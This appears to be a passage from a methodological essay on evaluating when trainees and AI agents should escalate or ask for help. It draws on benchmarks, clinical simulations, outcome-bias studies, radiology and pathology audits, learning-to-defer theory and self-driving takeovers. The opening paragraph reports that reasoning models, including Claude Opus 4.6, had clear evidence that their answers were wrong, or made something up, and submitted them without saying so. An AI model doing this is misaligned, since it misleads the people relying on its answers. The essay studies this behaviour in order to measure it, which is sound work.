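A model can notice that a question has a problem and still fail to abstain. The two reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without saying so. In 8 of 20 HiL-Bench SQL failures where Claude Opus 4.6 could have asked for help but pursued the wrong goal or made something up, an AI judge concluded that the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted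 it anyway. Recall counts these cases as missed escalations, along with those where the agent noticed nothing. The remedies differ, though, because an agent that already notices gaps needs to act on them rather than get better at spotting them.

*AbstentionBench* is a poorer guide to escalation than to abstention. If a question has no known answer, a supervisor can't supply one either, so a model should say that it doesn't know but has little reason to pass the question on. The benchmark also labels certain questions about current events unanswerable because the answer changed after the models' training data ended, but a newer model might know the new answer. To measure escalation, a tester should keep only the questions that a particular supervisor could resolve, such as the one about the dog.

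### Scripted emergencies for trainees

For a trainee, the tester can script a simulated patient who gets worse until the trainee is unable or not allowed to manage alone. Suppose a manikin represents the man with pneumonia. His blood pressure drops at minute five and is still dropping at minute ten despite fluids, and the hospital requires an attending's approval before a resident starts the next treatment. The resident can phone an actor playing the attending. The tester decides in advance that a call by minute fifteen is on time, a later one is late, and no call is a missed escalation. The actor playing the nurse also needs a script, because asking "Should we phone someone?" would hint that the resident should call.

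Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, ran a study with most of these elements. They filmed 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants from neurological intensive care units handling two simulated emergencies. In one, a patient with bleeding around the brain developed narrowed arteries and septic shock. In the other, pressure rose inside an injured patient's skull until he could no longer keep his airway open. Each participant worked alone with a manikin and a research team member who played the nurse. One of two raters then scored each video using a checklist of 43 actions across both scenarios.

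Before scoring the real videos, the raters scored practice videos and agreed on 80 of 86 items (93%, kappa 0.82). In the practice videos, members of the team acted out a weak performance and an expert one, and raters probably agree more easily on those than on ordinary performances. The researchers did not measure agreement on the real videos.

Participants who scored higher on the checklist also tended to get higher ratings from supervising physicians for how independently they could work (correlation 0.57). However, the raters who marked the videos had also given entrustment ratings and knew who the participants were, so their earlier opinions may have influenced their marks. Ratings from senior colleagues in the participants' own profession showed no correlation with checklist scores (−0.02), but only 17 participants had such a rating. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the senior colleagues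 seldom saw the participants manage patients.

The study did not report separately who called for help in the simulation or when. It covered escalation to a senior doctor only as one of the skills that supervisors rated from general experience. Physicians gave it a median of 4 out of 5, and the senior colleagues gave it a 5. A programme could learn much more from the same videos by noting the time of each call and comparing it with when the script made a call necessary. Two raters should easily agree on this, except when a participant only mentions to the nurse that they might need to phone someone.

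Like the HiL-Bench prompt, a simulation can affect how readily people ask for help. Trainees who walk into a room with a manikin and a camera expect an emergency, so they may call for help sooner than they would on a quiet ward at night.

### Adding cases with nothing missing

If every case requires help, a test can't show whether the test-taker knows when not to ask. Every scored HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers. The precision component of Ask-F1 penalises unnecessary questions, but an agent that asks something on every task never faces one where it should have asked nothing. HiL-Bench also has a complete version of each task, used to measure ability, but it reports question counts only for the versions with blockers. Letting agents ask questions on the complete versions would provide the missing control.

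Several other tests include such controls. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, mixes vague and fully specified instructions. Its agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones and made the right choice on 83.95% of the whole set. Other training methods with similar asking rates on the vague instructions differed considerably in overall accuracy, which a test with only vague instructions would not have shown. *AbstentionBench* found that models seldom abstained on answerable questions, so it concentrated on recall.

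Huang and colleagues paired the complete version of each task with six versions in which the goal, the background or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. They ran 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often on the complete tasks but came fourth and fifth of the five models when information was unclear or missing. On the incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

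Nobody answered those requests, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask could not finish and was counted as unsuccessful. However, Huang and colleagues also recorded the requests separately.

A test can also check for unneeded questions within an incomplete task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes *LHAW* as a set of 285 task versions with information removed. *LHAW* (2026) flags any question about something that was never removed or that the task clearly states. This is fairer than checking whether a question appears in a registry, because it only penalises questions that the agent could have answered by reading. But it doesn't show what the agent would do when nothing is missing.

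In a simulation, the control could be a second patient with pneumonia whose blood pressure drops at minute five but recovers after fluids. The resident should treat him without phoning the attending. The tester shouldn't tell her how many of the night's patients will need an attending. The first ten minutes of both cases should look as similar as possible, or she could learn to recognise the emergency from an irrelevant detail of the script.

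Precision depends on the share of test cases that need help. Suppose a resident calls in 90% of the cases that need an attending and 20% of those that don't. If 50 of 100 test cases need an attending, she makes 45 warranted calls and 10 unneeded ones, so her precision is 82%. On a ward where only 10 cases in 100 need an attending, she would make 9 warranted calls and 18 unneeded ones, for a precision of 33%. The tester should therefore report the two calling rates separately and calculate precision only with an estimate of how often real cases need help.

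## Judging escalations by what happened afterwards

A scorer could use later outcomes to label earlier decisions, without recruiting a panel or writing a list of triggers. Many cases on an ordinary night shift have outcomes that become known, even though nobody designed them as tests. By the next evening, the man with pneumonia is either recovering or in intensive care. Similarly, a few weeks after a booking site opens, its owner knows whether the agent's refund rule was the one she wanted.

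### Wrong answers and harmful ones

A scorer who uses results has to choose whether to check that the resident's own plan was correct or that the patient avoided harm, and the answers often differ. If the man needed a drug to raise his blood pressure and the resident gave him only fluids, her plan was wrong, but he may recover because the day team started the drug at eight. He may also die of the infection even if she treated him correctly.

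Judging the same overnight radiology reports by different outcomes can give very different answers. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, examined 993 CT and MRI scans that residents in Nottingham reported at night and consultants (the British term for attendings) reviewed the next morning. The consultants disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%) the difference could have changed the patient's treatment, and in 18 of those (1.8% of all scans) the resident had missed or misread something critical. A review of the discrepant cases two years later found no documented harm.

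Suppose the residents had reported all 993 scans without asking anyone. A scorer who counted every wrong report as a missed escalation would find 144. Counting only errors that could affect treatment would give 56, and counting only errors that caused harm would give none. Harm is a particularly poor guide here because the consultants corrected the reports within hours, which may be why nobody was hurt. If so, a harm standard would credit the residents for the consultants' work.

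### Fifty warranted calls, 48 good results

By definition, whether a call is warranted depends on the risk at the time of the decision, but whichever result the scorer chooses comes only afterwards. This mismatch is clearest when errors are rare but serious. Suppose a resident meets 50 cases in which her own plan has a 4% chance of containing a serious error, and the hospital has set the cost ratio at 50, so one serious error counts as much as 50 calls. With a reliable attending, the confidence threshold is 98%. She is only 96% likely to be right, so all 50 cases warrant a call. Phoning about every case takes 50 calls, while handling them all alone leads to an expected 50 × 0.04 = 2 serious errors, which count as much as 100 calls.

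About 48 of her plans would still have worked. A scorer who judges by results will mark those 48 calls as unneeded and put her precision at 4%, when it is really 100%. If she handles all 50 cases alone, the same scorer will count about two missed escalations instead of 50.

Residents with identical judgment will also get different scores by luck. If 100 residents each called for help with 50 such cases, around 13 would have been right every time and would get a precision of 0%, while around 14 would have been wrong at least four times and would get 8% or more.

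Judging by results mislabels a larger share of borderline requests when a mistake would do more damage. When a resident's chance of being right is just below the threshold, asking for help is warranted, but her own plan would still work about 75% of the time if a mistake is 4 times as bad as asking, and about 98% of the time if it is 50 times as bad. In all those cases, her request would wrongly be judged unnecessary.

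People make the same error when they call an emergency department visit unnecessary because the final diagnosis was minor. A patient with chest pain can't know at home that he has indigestion, because he needs the hospital's tests to find out.

People can also learn the wrong threshold from results. A resident who hears that 48 of her 50 calls were unneeded will probably call less. One bad result can have the opposite effect, as it did for a primary care physician interviewed for *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*. A nurse he knew came to him with back pain and asked to see an orthopaedic specialist. He ordered an ECG, which showed a heart attack, and she later died. He had made no error, but he now sends patients with similar symptoms to hospital on the slightest suspicion. His new threshold may be better, but a single death is very little evidence that it is.

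### How knowing the result affects reviewers

Attendings can show outcome bias even when they know the exact risks. When they don't know the exact risks, learning that a bad result happened may also lead them to overestimate how likely it was (hindsight bias).

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by stating the probabilities. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, good results raised the rating by 0.70 points. The experiment probably understates the effect, because the students saw both versions of each case and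 many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and reached the same general conclusion.

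In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated choices between gambles with known odds after learning what the rejected option would have paid. They rated choices about 5 points lower, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the rejected option would have done better. An attending who tells a resident "your plan was fine, you needn't have called" may be making the same mistake by faulting the call because acting alone, the option the resident rejected, would have worked.

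Experienced doctors show the bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

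The closest evidence on scoring trainees comes from *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 62 Dutch supervisors marked residents in six written cases where the resident settled on one diagnosis without considering another. In one case, the resident treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and did not think of a blood clot in the lung. Supervisors gave the residents an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the resident had missed the other diagnosis. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same reasoning passed or failed depending on what the patient turned out to have. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the resident's process, so someone reading only the comments might not have suspected that the result had affected the marks.

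Those averages don't show whether bad results made the supervisors too harsh or good results made them too lenient. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added a group that wasn't told the result. They asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to judge four cases, with care ranging from excellent to poor.

| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate after a bad result | Rated adequate with no result given | Rated adequate after a good result |
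|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Good care looked inadequate when the result was bad, and a good result made poor care look better than it was. The result made no significant difference in the fourth case, a headache that received excellent care.

Plaum and colleagues also asked how likely a bad result had been. For the abdominal pain case, physicians who heard no result estimated 14.9% on average, while those who heard that the result was bad estimated 32.4%. That difference can reverse a label. If a reviewer treats the estimate as the chance that a resident acting alone would be wrong, and the cost ratio is 5, a call is warranted when the estimate exceeds 20%. A reviewer who doesn't know the result will then say that the resident could act alone, while one who knows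 it was bad will mark a missed escalation.

PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises hospitals to hide the results of cases from the people reviewing them. A hospital that does this can still pick cases for review because they went badly, as long as it mixes in cases that went well. Otherwise, reviewers could guess that any case they received had gone badly, and they would never see poor decisions that happened to turn out fine.

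### Specialties that check nearly every case

In some kinds of work a more reliable answer arrives routinely, so a scorer doesn't have to wait for harm. Consultants reviewed all but 21 of the 1,014 scans that the Nottingham residents reported overnight. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes how a resident may read a head scan as normal, and the emergency physician may send the patient home with a diagnosis of benign headache, before a staff radiologist finds bleeding in the brain on review up to 36 hours later.

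Pathologists have a similar check. A surgeon may send tissue to a pathologist, who freezes it, cuts a thin slice and examines it during the operation. The laboratory later prepares permanent sections, usually from tissue preserved in formalin, which give a more dependable diagnosis. A pathologist who is unsure can defer, telling the surgeon to wait for the permanent section. This is an abstention, and also an escalation if a colleague takes over the case.

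*A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy* covers 3,675 frozen-section diagnoses over three years. The pathologists deferred 114 (3.1%). Of the rest, 96 (2.7%) disagreed with the final diagnosis. These 96 are the obvious place to look for missed deferrals, but they don't all necessarily reflect poor judgment about when to defer.

In *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section*, Albright, Isaacson and Robinson (2026) found 48 discrepancies among 1,844 head and neck cases (2.6%) that would have changed the operation. In 23 of these, the pathologist had misread the slide. In another 23, the diseased tissue was not on the slide because staff had sampled the wrong part of the specimen or had not cut deeply enough into the frozen block. The remaining two were technical errors. A pathologist who sees only healthy tissue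 may have no reason to defer. In some of the cases, the amount of tissue left in the block should have prompted staff to cut deeper, but not to wait for the permanent section.

Unneeded deferrals are harder to find. *Fifth generation telepathology systems. Workflow analysis of the robotic dynamic telepathology Component* reports deferral rates from 4.79% to 21.26% for ten pathologists who examined slides remotely, a wider spread than chance would explain. The pathologists with the highest rates may have deferred cases that their colleagues would have diagnosed, or they may have received harder cases. Published figures for unnecessary deferrals are scarce, probably because the permanent section shows what the tissue was but not what the pathologist would have said without deferring. Even if she had written down a correct diagnosis before deferring, the deferral would still have been needed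 if she was only 60% sure.

The later answer can also depend on opinion. In Nottingham, the reviewing consultant decided what counted as a discrepancy in the resident's report, and a single trainee radiologist graded how serious it was. According to PSNet, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't. A consultant who hears in the morning that a patient got worse overnight may therefore find more on the scan. Permanent sections are a stronger check than a second opinion on the same image because they give the pathologist better slides and often more tissue.

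### An AI agent that investigates fraud

With simulated data, evaluators can know the right answer to every case. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used artificial records of mobile-money transactions, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A conventional statistical model scored the transactions, and an AI agent built on Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of which were fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the model's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases, then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

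The agent never chose to escalate. It was right in 39 cases and wrong in 21, while treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right in 43. Sharma then devised a rule that sends a case to a human if the agent's decision differs from the model's and the model's score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. In one, the model had given a large withdrawal a score of 0.677, but the agent cleared it because the closest legitimate example was more similar to it than the closest fraudulent one.

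If a case warrants escalation whenever the agent's answer is wrong, the rule has a precision of 100%. But 19 errors remained among the 58 cases it did not escalate, so its recall is 2 out of 21, or about 10%.

Perfect precision on two cases is weak evidence that the rule works. Picking two of the 60 cases at random would find two errors 12% of the time. The agent contradicted the model in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, so picking two of those eight at random would find two errors 54% of the time. The score limits may therefore have added nothing to simply escalating disagreements. Sharma also wrote the rule after inspecting these cases, so the paper calls the result exploratory. Even on new cases, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true precision as low as 16%, using a 95% confidence interval.

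The rule also looks poor when errors are weighed against escalations. If one error counts as much as four escalations (a cost ratio of 4) and the human reviewer is reliable, the rule's two escalations and 19 errors add up to 2 + 19 × 4, or 78 escalations, compared with 60 for sending every case to the reviewer. This comparison applies only to this sample. In the full test data, fraud made up about 0.18% of the transactions that a basic version of the model scored in the same range, so both the agent's error rate and the value of a review could be very different.

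Even with perfect fraud labels, the 39 correct answers don't all show that the agent was right to handle the case alone. It was right 65% of the time on a sample where a coin toss would be right half the time, so some of those answers were probably lucky.

### What results can show over many cases

Results have an advantage over panels and written criteria because they need not depend on what supervisors believe. If all of a hospital's attendings underrate the danger of a condition, the hospital can discover the mistake by counting how often residents' plans for patients with that condition fail.

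Dean and colleagues' figures allow a small test of whether senior residents need less help. Of the reports by the most senior group, 5.3% contained an error that could have affected treatment, compared with 4.6% for the most junior. The difference could easily be chance, and the seniors may have read harder scans or been readier to commit themselves to a diagnosis. Still, the figures don't support letting seniors work unchecked because of their rank.

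Baron and Hershey accept two indirect uses of results. A reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can treat a bad result as a clue that the risk was high. The results of many similar decisions can also show how high the risk usually is. A programme can use those results to check whether its residents' stated risks are accurate.

Suppose residents write down a 4% risk of serious error each time they meet a certain kind of case. If a serious error is 50 times as bad as making a call, those cases warrant a call when the true risk is above 2%. In 50 cases, a 4% risk produces two errors on average and a 2% risk produces one, so 50 results are too few to tell the two risks apart. In 1,000 cases, a 4% risk will usually produce between 28 and 52 errors, and a 2% risk between 11 and 29. The programme can then judge with some confidence whether this kind of case warrants a call.

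In the Nottingham data, errors that could have affected treatment occurred in 8.3% of body scans, 7.8% of musculoskeletal scans, 4.5% of brain and other neurological scans, and 1.1% of vascular scans. If such an error is 20 times as bad as a call for help, a call is warranted when the risk of error is above 5%. A resident who knew nothing else about a scan should then ask for help with body and musculoskeletal scans and report the others on her own. The vascular figure is based on one error in 93 scans, though, so the true rate could be nearly 6%.

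This method works only if residents record their estimates before they learn the result, and if the programme finds out what happened in every case or in a fair sample, including cases nobody would normally review. The result must also reflect the resident's own plan. If an attending corrects the plan before it reaches the patient, a dangerous kind of case will look safe.

Risk estimates can also be right on average but poor for individual cases. A resident who writes 4% for every case will look accurate if half the cases carry no risk and the other half carry 8%. At a cost ratio of 50, only the second half warrant a call, and her estimates don't distinguish them from the rest. The programme should therefore check that errors become more common as the stated risk rises, as well as checking that the total is about right.

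However many results a programme collects, they have no bearing on calls that depend on authority or a duty to notify.

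## Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Under a counterfactual standard, the scorer judges a resident's call for help by whether passing the case to the attending led to a better result than acting alone would have. Knowing that the resident's own plan would have failed isn't enough, because the attending's plan might have failed too. The scorer has to compare two results for the same case, even though only one of them happens.

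### Two possible results for every case

Statisticians call these results potential outcomes. For the man with pneumonia, one is how he does if the resident phones at three o'clock, and the other is how he does if she gives fluids and waits. The effect of the call is the difference between them. If she phones and he recovers, nobody can observe whether he would have recovered without the call.

Comparing accuracy on escalated cases with accuracy on the rest can make useful escalation look harmful when the agent keeps the easier cases. Suppose an agent is right on 92% of the cases it keeps, and supervisors are right on 80% of the cases it escalates. If the agent would have been right on only 63% of the escalated cases by itself, escalation raised accuracy on those cases by 17 percentage points.

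*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) evaluates escalation the way medical researchers evaluate a drug. In the systems it studies, a statistical model scores each case, with higher scores where a human is more likely than the model to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the system passes the case to a human. Passing the case on is the treatment, and whether the answer is correct is the outcome. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the effect on a single case is the human's result minus the model's. It is +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

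A scorer can calculate this effect for every escalated case if the model's answer was recorded and someone later establishes the correct answer. For instance, a model that filters posts for hate speech can classify a post with almost no extra computation, even when a human moderator makes the decision.

### A hundred escalations with shadow answers

A coding agent that stops to ask a question may not have settled on its own answer, so the scorer has to ask for one. This "shadow answer" is what the trainee or agent would have acted on without help, and the scorer records it before help arrives. Suppose an agent gives a shadow answer each time it escalates, and the scorer later learns the right answers to 100 escalated cases.

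| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's shadow answer right** | 55 | 8 |
| **Agent's shadow answer wrong** | 25 | 12 |

A scorer who calls an escalation warranted whenever the agent would have erred will mark 37 of the 100 escalations as warranted, including 12 that brought no gain because the supervisor was wrong too. The scorer will mark the other 63 as unneeded, without distinguishing the 55 where the supervisor confirmed a right answer from the 8 where the supervisor replaced it with a wrong one.

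By the counterfactual standard, there were 25 gains, 8 losses and 67 cases with no change. The net gain is 17 right answers, or 17 percentage points, before counting the burden of asking. Since it took 100 escalations to avoid 17 errors, escalating was worthwhile only if an error is more than 5.9 times as bad as an escalation. If an error is 4 times as bad, avoiding 17 errors justifies only 68 escalations, so the agent asked too much. If an error is 10 times as bad, it justifies 170, so the 100 escalations were worthwhile.

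The table also shows where the agent could improve. If it recognised 40 of the 55 cases in which both were right and stopped escalating them, it would get the same net gain from 60 escalations, which would be worthwhile even at a cost ratio of 4. But 100 cases give only a rough estimate. The true net gain could plausibly be from 6 to 28 points, so escalating might become worthwhile at a cost ratio as high as about 16 or as low as 3.6.

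### Why the supervisor's skill counts

Chow's rule for rejecting inputs applies the same penalty to every rejection, no matter who handles the input next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue that a model working with a person should take that person's strengths and weaknesses into account, an approach they call learning to defer. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take over is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They prove that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person who takes over has the same expected loss on every case.

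Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best rule is for the model to pass a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. Adding a penalty for asking leads to the threshold for a fallible supervisor.

Mozannar and Sontag also give an example in which an expert classifies one group of cases perfectly, while a simple model can learn to handle only the other group. A model that tries to learn both will probably do badly on both, so it should concentrate on the group the expert finds hard and pass the rest to the expert. Its shadow answers for the cases it passes on may then be terrible, but this reflects a sensible division of work as long as it does pass them on.

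A request can therefore be warranted with one supervisor and not with another. In the 12 cases where both were wrong, the agent may have been right to doubt itself but asked someone who couldn't help. If it couldn't choose its supervisor or know that person's record, penalising it for the supervisor's unusual weaknesses would be unfair. The scorer could instead use the average accuracy of supervisors on that kind of case. Madras and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could learn from the decisions of many people rather than one.

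### Gains and losses in real data

Palomba and colleagues applied their method to seven systems, using one artificial and four real datasets. In the hate-speech data, when the most accurate system passed about 10% of posts to a human, accuracy on those posts was 29.5 percentage points higher than it would have been if the model had classified them. Passing on every post would have raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The much larger gain on the selected posts is good evidence that the system selected the right ones.

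Researchers usually report the change in accuracy across all cases, which is the gain on escalated cases multiplied by the share escalated. Here that would be about 3 points (29.5 × 10%), which a reader could easily dismiss as negligible even though the escalations were well chosen.

Handing over about 20% of chest X-rays raised accuracy on those images by 20.9 points. The gain was 26.2 points for men, but smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero for women. The system handed over only about 175 X-rays at that threshold, which is too few to conclude that women got no benefit, but the difference is reason enough for the hospital to check.

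Humans made the results worse in a task classifying images of galaxies. When the system passed more than about 30% of the images to a human "expert", accuracy on those images fell. The expert was one person picked at random from 30 annotators, and the majority of the 30 defined the right answer. A programme whose supervisors are no better than its agents could get the same result.

### When the agent's own answer is missing

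When an outside auditor may not be able to get the model's answers for escalated cases, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of the escalation threshold. Suppose a system escalates every case with a score of 0.70 or more. Cases that score 0.69 and 0.71 should be about equally hard, but the model answers the first group and humans answer the second. If the model gets 55% right just below the threshold and humans get 80% right just above it, escalating a borderline case raises accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Researchers fit a line to the accuracy on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

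This comparison relies on a continuity assumption. The average accuracies that humans and the model would each achieve must change smoothly with the score, without a jump at the threshold. The assumption fails if people try harder because they know the model has passed a case on, or if someone adjusts scores to put a case on a particular side of the threshold.

Researchers can't confirm the assumption, because they never see humans' answers below the threshold or the model's answers above it. But they can look for signs that it is false. An unusual number of cases just to one side of the threshold suggests that someone is adjusting scores. Cases just above and just below the threshold should also match on traits that escalation can't affect, such as patients' ages. A jump in accuracy at some other score, where cases don't switch between the model and humans, is also suspicious.

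Most of the local effects that Palomba and colleagues estimated from real data were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One exception was a gain of 34.8 points in the hate-speech data, for a system that passed on about 10% of posts. We can use the cost rule to check that system's threshold. At the best threshold, the gain from a borderline escalation exactly offsets the cost of asking. If the cost ratio is 4, that gain should be 25 points, so a gain of 34.8 suggests that the system should escalate more. If the ratio is 2, the gain should be 50 points, so the system should escalate less.

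This method can't label single cases or estimate the effect of escalating cases far from the threshold. It also needs a numerical score, so it can't be used when a resident relies on her own judgment. A hospital could use it if residents had to phone whenever a score based on the patient's vital signs reached 7. Unusually many sixes in the records would suggest that staff were rounding down to avoid waking the attending.

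### Ways to supply the missing result

| Method | Supplies the missing result for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow answers | Escalated cases | Giving the answer may change it |
| Double reading | All cases that two people read | Cost of the second reader |
| Random assignment | Groups of cases, on average | Some cases may go without help |
| Simulation or replay | Any moment that engineers can reconstruct | Predicting how other people would react |

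Shadow answers don't reveal missed escalations, because the supervisor's answer is missing in cases the agent handled alone. Double reading, in which two people answer every case separately, provides that answer. Suppose a supervisor independently answers a random 100 of the cases an agent kept, and only the supervisor is right in four and only the agent is right in one. Escalating all such cases would give three more correct answers per 100, so it would be worthwhile only if an error were more than 33 times as bad as an escalation.

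Consultants in Nottingham reread nearly every overnight scan, but their opinion was also the reference standard, so a resident could never be scored as right when the consultant was wrong. A scorer needs a third source for the right answer, such as a later operation or test, to count the cases where a second opinion made the answer worse as well as those where it made it better.

Random assignment is the most convincing method statistically, because chance decides which cases get help. But Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical or unethical to decide at random which cases go to a human expert. No hospital should ignore a resident's call about a deteriorating patient to find out how well the resident copes alone. A programme can still add help at random, by having attendings review some of the cases that residents meant to handle alone. Evaluators could withhold help from an agent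 at random when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as in drafts that someone will check anyway.

A field experiment also has to include the right comparison. To judge an escalation, a scorer needs to know what would have happened if the agent had kept the chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in Alibaba's customer service that compared chats an AI agent began with chats that humans handled throughout. When the agent escalated because of its technical limits, humans could make up for those limits, although the chats took 19.1% longer than comparable human-only ones. When humans took over after the customer had become upset, chats took 40.8% longer and human help was much less effective. These figures measure the effect of starting with the agent rather than the effect of escalating, though they suggest that some of the escalations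 should have come sooner.

### Simulating the moments after a takeover

In 2019, cars belonging to Waymo, a company that develops self-driving taxis, drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any time. Like a request for help, a takeover leaves no record of what would have happened without it, although these cars didn't ask for help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company estimates this. Engineers give the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover and simulate where the car would have driven over the next few seconds. For the published results, they used the software that was running at the time, because later versions had been improved using lessons from these takeovers.

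The engineers then check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else on the road. An overlap doesn't prove they would have crashed. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that he isn't going to cross and takes over to keep going. The driver behind never had to brake, so her recorded path might run into the simulated car, which slows down. In such cases, Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, including their reaction time.

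In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact. It would be wrong to mark all of those as unneeded, because nearly all takeovers were made for reasons other than safety, and operators have to act before they can be certain of a crash. The simulations predicted 29 contacts, and there were 18 actual contacts during the testing and a smaller number of driverless miles. Schwall and colleagues call the method "informative, but not definitive", partly because it uses one predicted reaction for each situation, while real drivers' reaction times vary enough to determine whether a collision happens.

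*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo has since used such simulations when deciding whether to approve new software. The company combines observed and simulated collisions into a predicted rate per million miles, broken down by severity, and compares it with a benchmark based on human drivers. The simulations are used to estimate the risk of a whole policy, so nobody has to judge whether an operator was right from a single simulated crash.

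Waymo (2026) has also introduced a model of how a careful and competent human would avoid a collision, which it uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. This compares the car with a different driver. To judge what a call for help achieved, a scorer has to predict what this particular resident, rather than a good one, would have done without it.

### Replaying an AI agent's work

Software agents are easier to test in this way because a tester can often restore the files and messages exactly as they were. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers remove one document from a search agent's list of ten results, keep everything up to that step identical, and let the agent continue. A tester could use the same method on a request for help by restoring the agent to the moment it asked, then giving it the supervisor's answer in some replays and telling it in the others that nobody is available.

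An agent may get a single shadow answer right by luck, so it helps to repeat the replays. Suppose it completes the task correctly in 85 of 100 replays with help and 50 of 100 without. The gain is about 35 points, give or take 12. At a cost ratio of 10, a gain of 10 points is enough to justify asking, so the request was clearly warranted. A resident's night shift can't be replayed, so the scorer has to estimate these probabilities from her record on similar patients.

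In a long task, however, acting alone can mean several things. If an agent doesn't ask about the booking site's refund policy at step 12, it might guess, ask at step 30 after writing most of the code, or build a setting that lets the owner choose later. The early question may save only some rework if the tester lets the agent ask later, but it may look essential if the tester blocks all further questions. The tester should choose which alternative to compare against before running any replays, and report it with the result. Telling the agent that nobody is available may also make it more careful than if it had decided not to ask.

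### Asking trainees to commit to a plan

The most practical shadow answer for trainees is a plan that they commit to before getting advice. Before phoning, the resident might write "another litre of fluid, check again at four, 70% sure". If the attending instead tells her to start a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, two doctors who didn't take the call can later compare the plans without knowing whose is whose. In an emergency, she should phone first and skip the note.

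This would be a small change for trainees who already make a plan before asking for help, as Kennedy and colleagues saw some do. The radiology residents in Nottingham also committed to an answer, because they wrote their overnight reports before consultants reviewed them.

Writing the plan down can change it. A resident who has to explain her reasoning may notice a mistake she would otherwise have acted on. Her written plan would then be better than what she would have done, and the call would look less useful than it was. She might also take less care because she knows the attending will correct her, or write what she expects the attending to say. If she works out the answer and no longer needs to call, the case drops out of the sample of escalations.

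The requirement also makes calling more work, and the residents who most need help may be the least able to produce a plan. They should be free to write "I don't know". The scorer can then use the treatment already under way as the shadow answer, since it would probably have continued. A programme could require written plans on randomly chosen shifts and compare how often residents call with and without the requirement. If residents call less on the shifts that require plans, the programme should find out whether they are solving more problems themselves or avoiding the paperwork.

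Seeing the plan may also influence the attending. If he would have heard it during the call anyway, his reaction is part of the call's effect, and the comparison is still fair. But if he sees it only because the scorer collected it, the scorer has changed the result she is trying to measure. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example saw the shadow answers only because they were collected for scoring, and adopted the agent's mistake in five of the 25 cases where he would otherwise have corrected it. The gains would drop from 25 to 20, and the net gain from 17 points to 12. The scorer can avoid this by keeping the written plan sealed until the call is over.

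### Prudent calls that changed nothing

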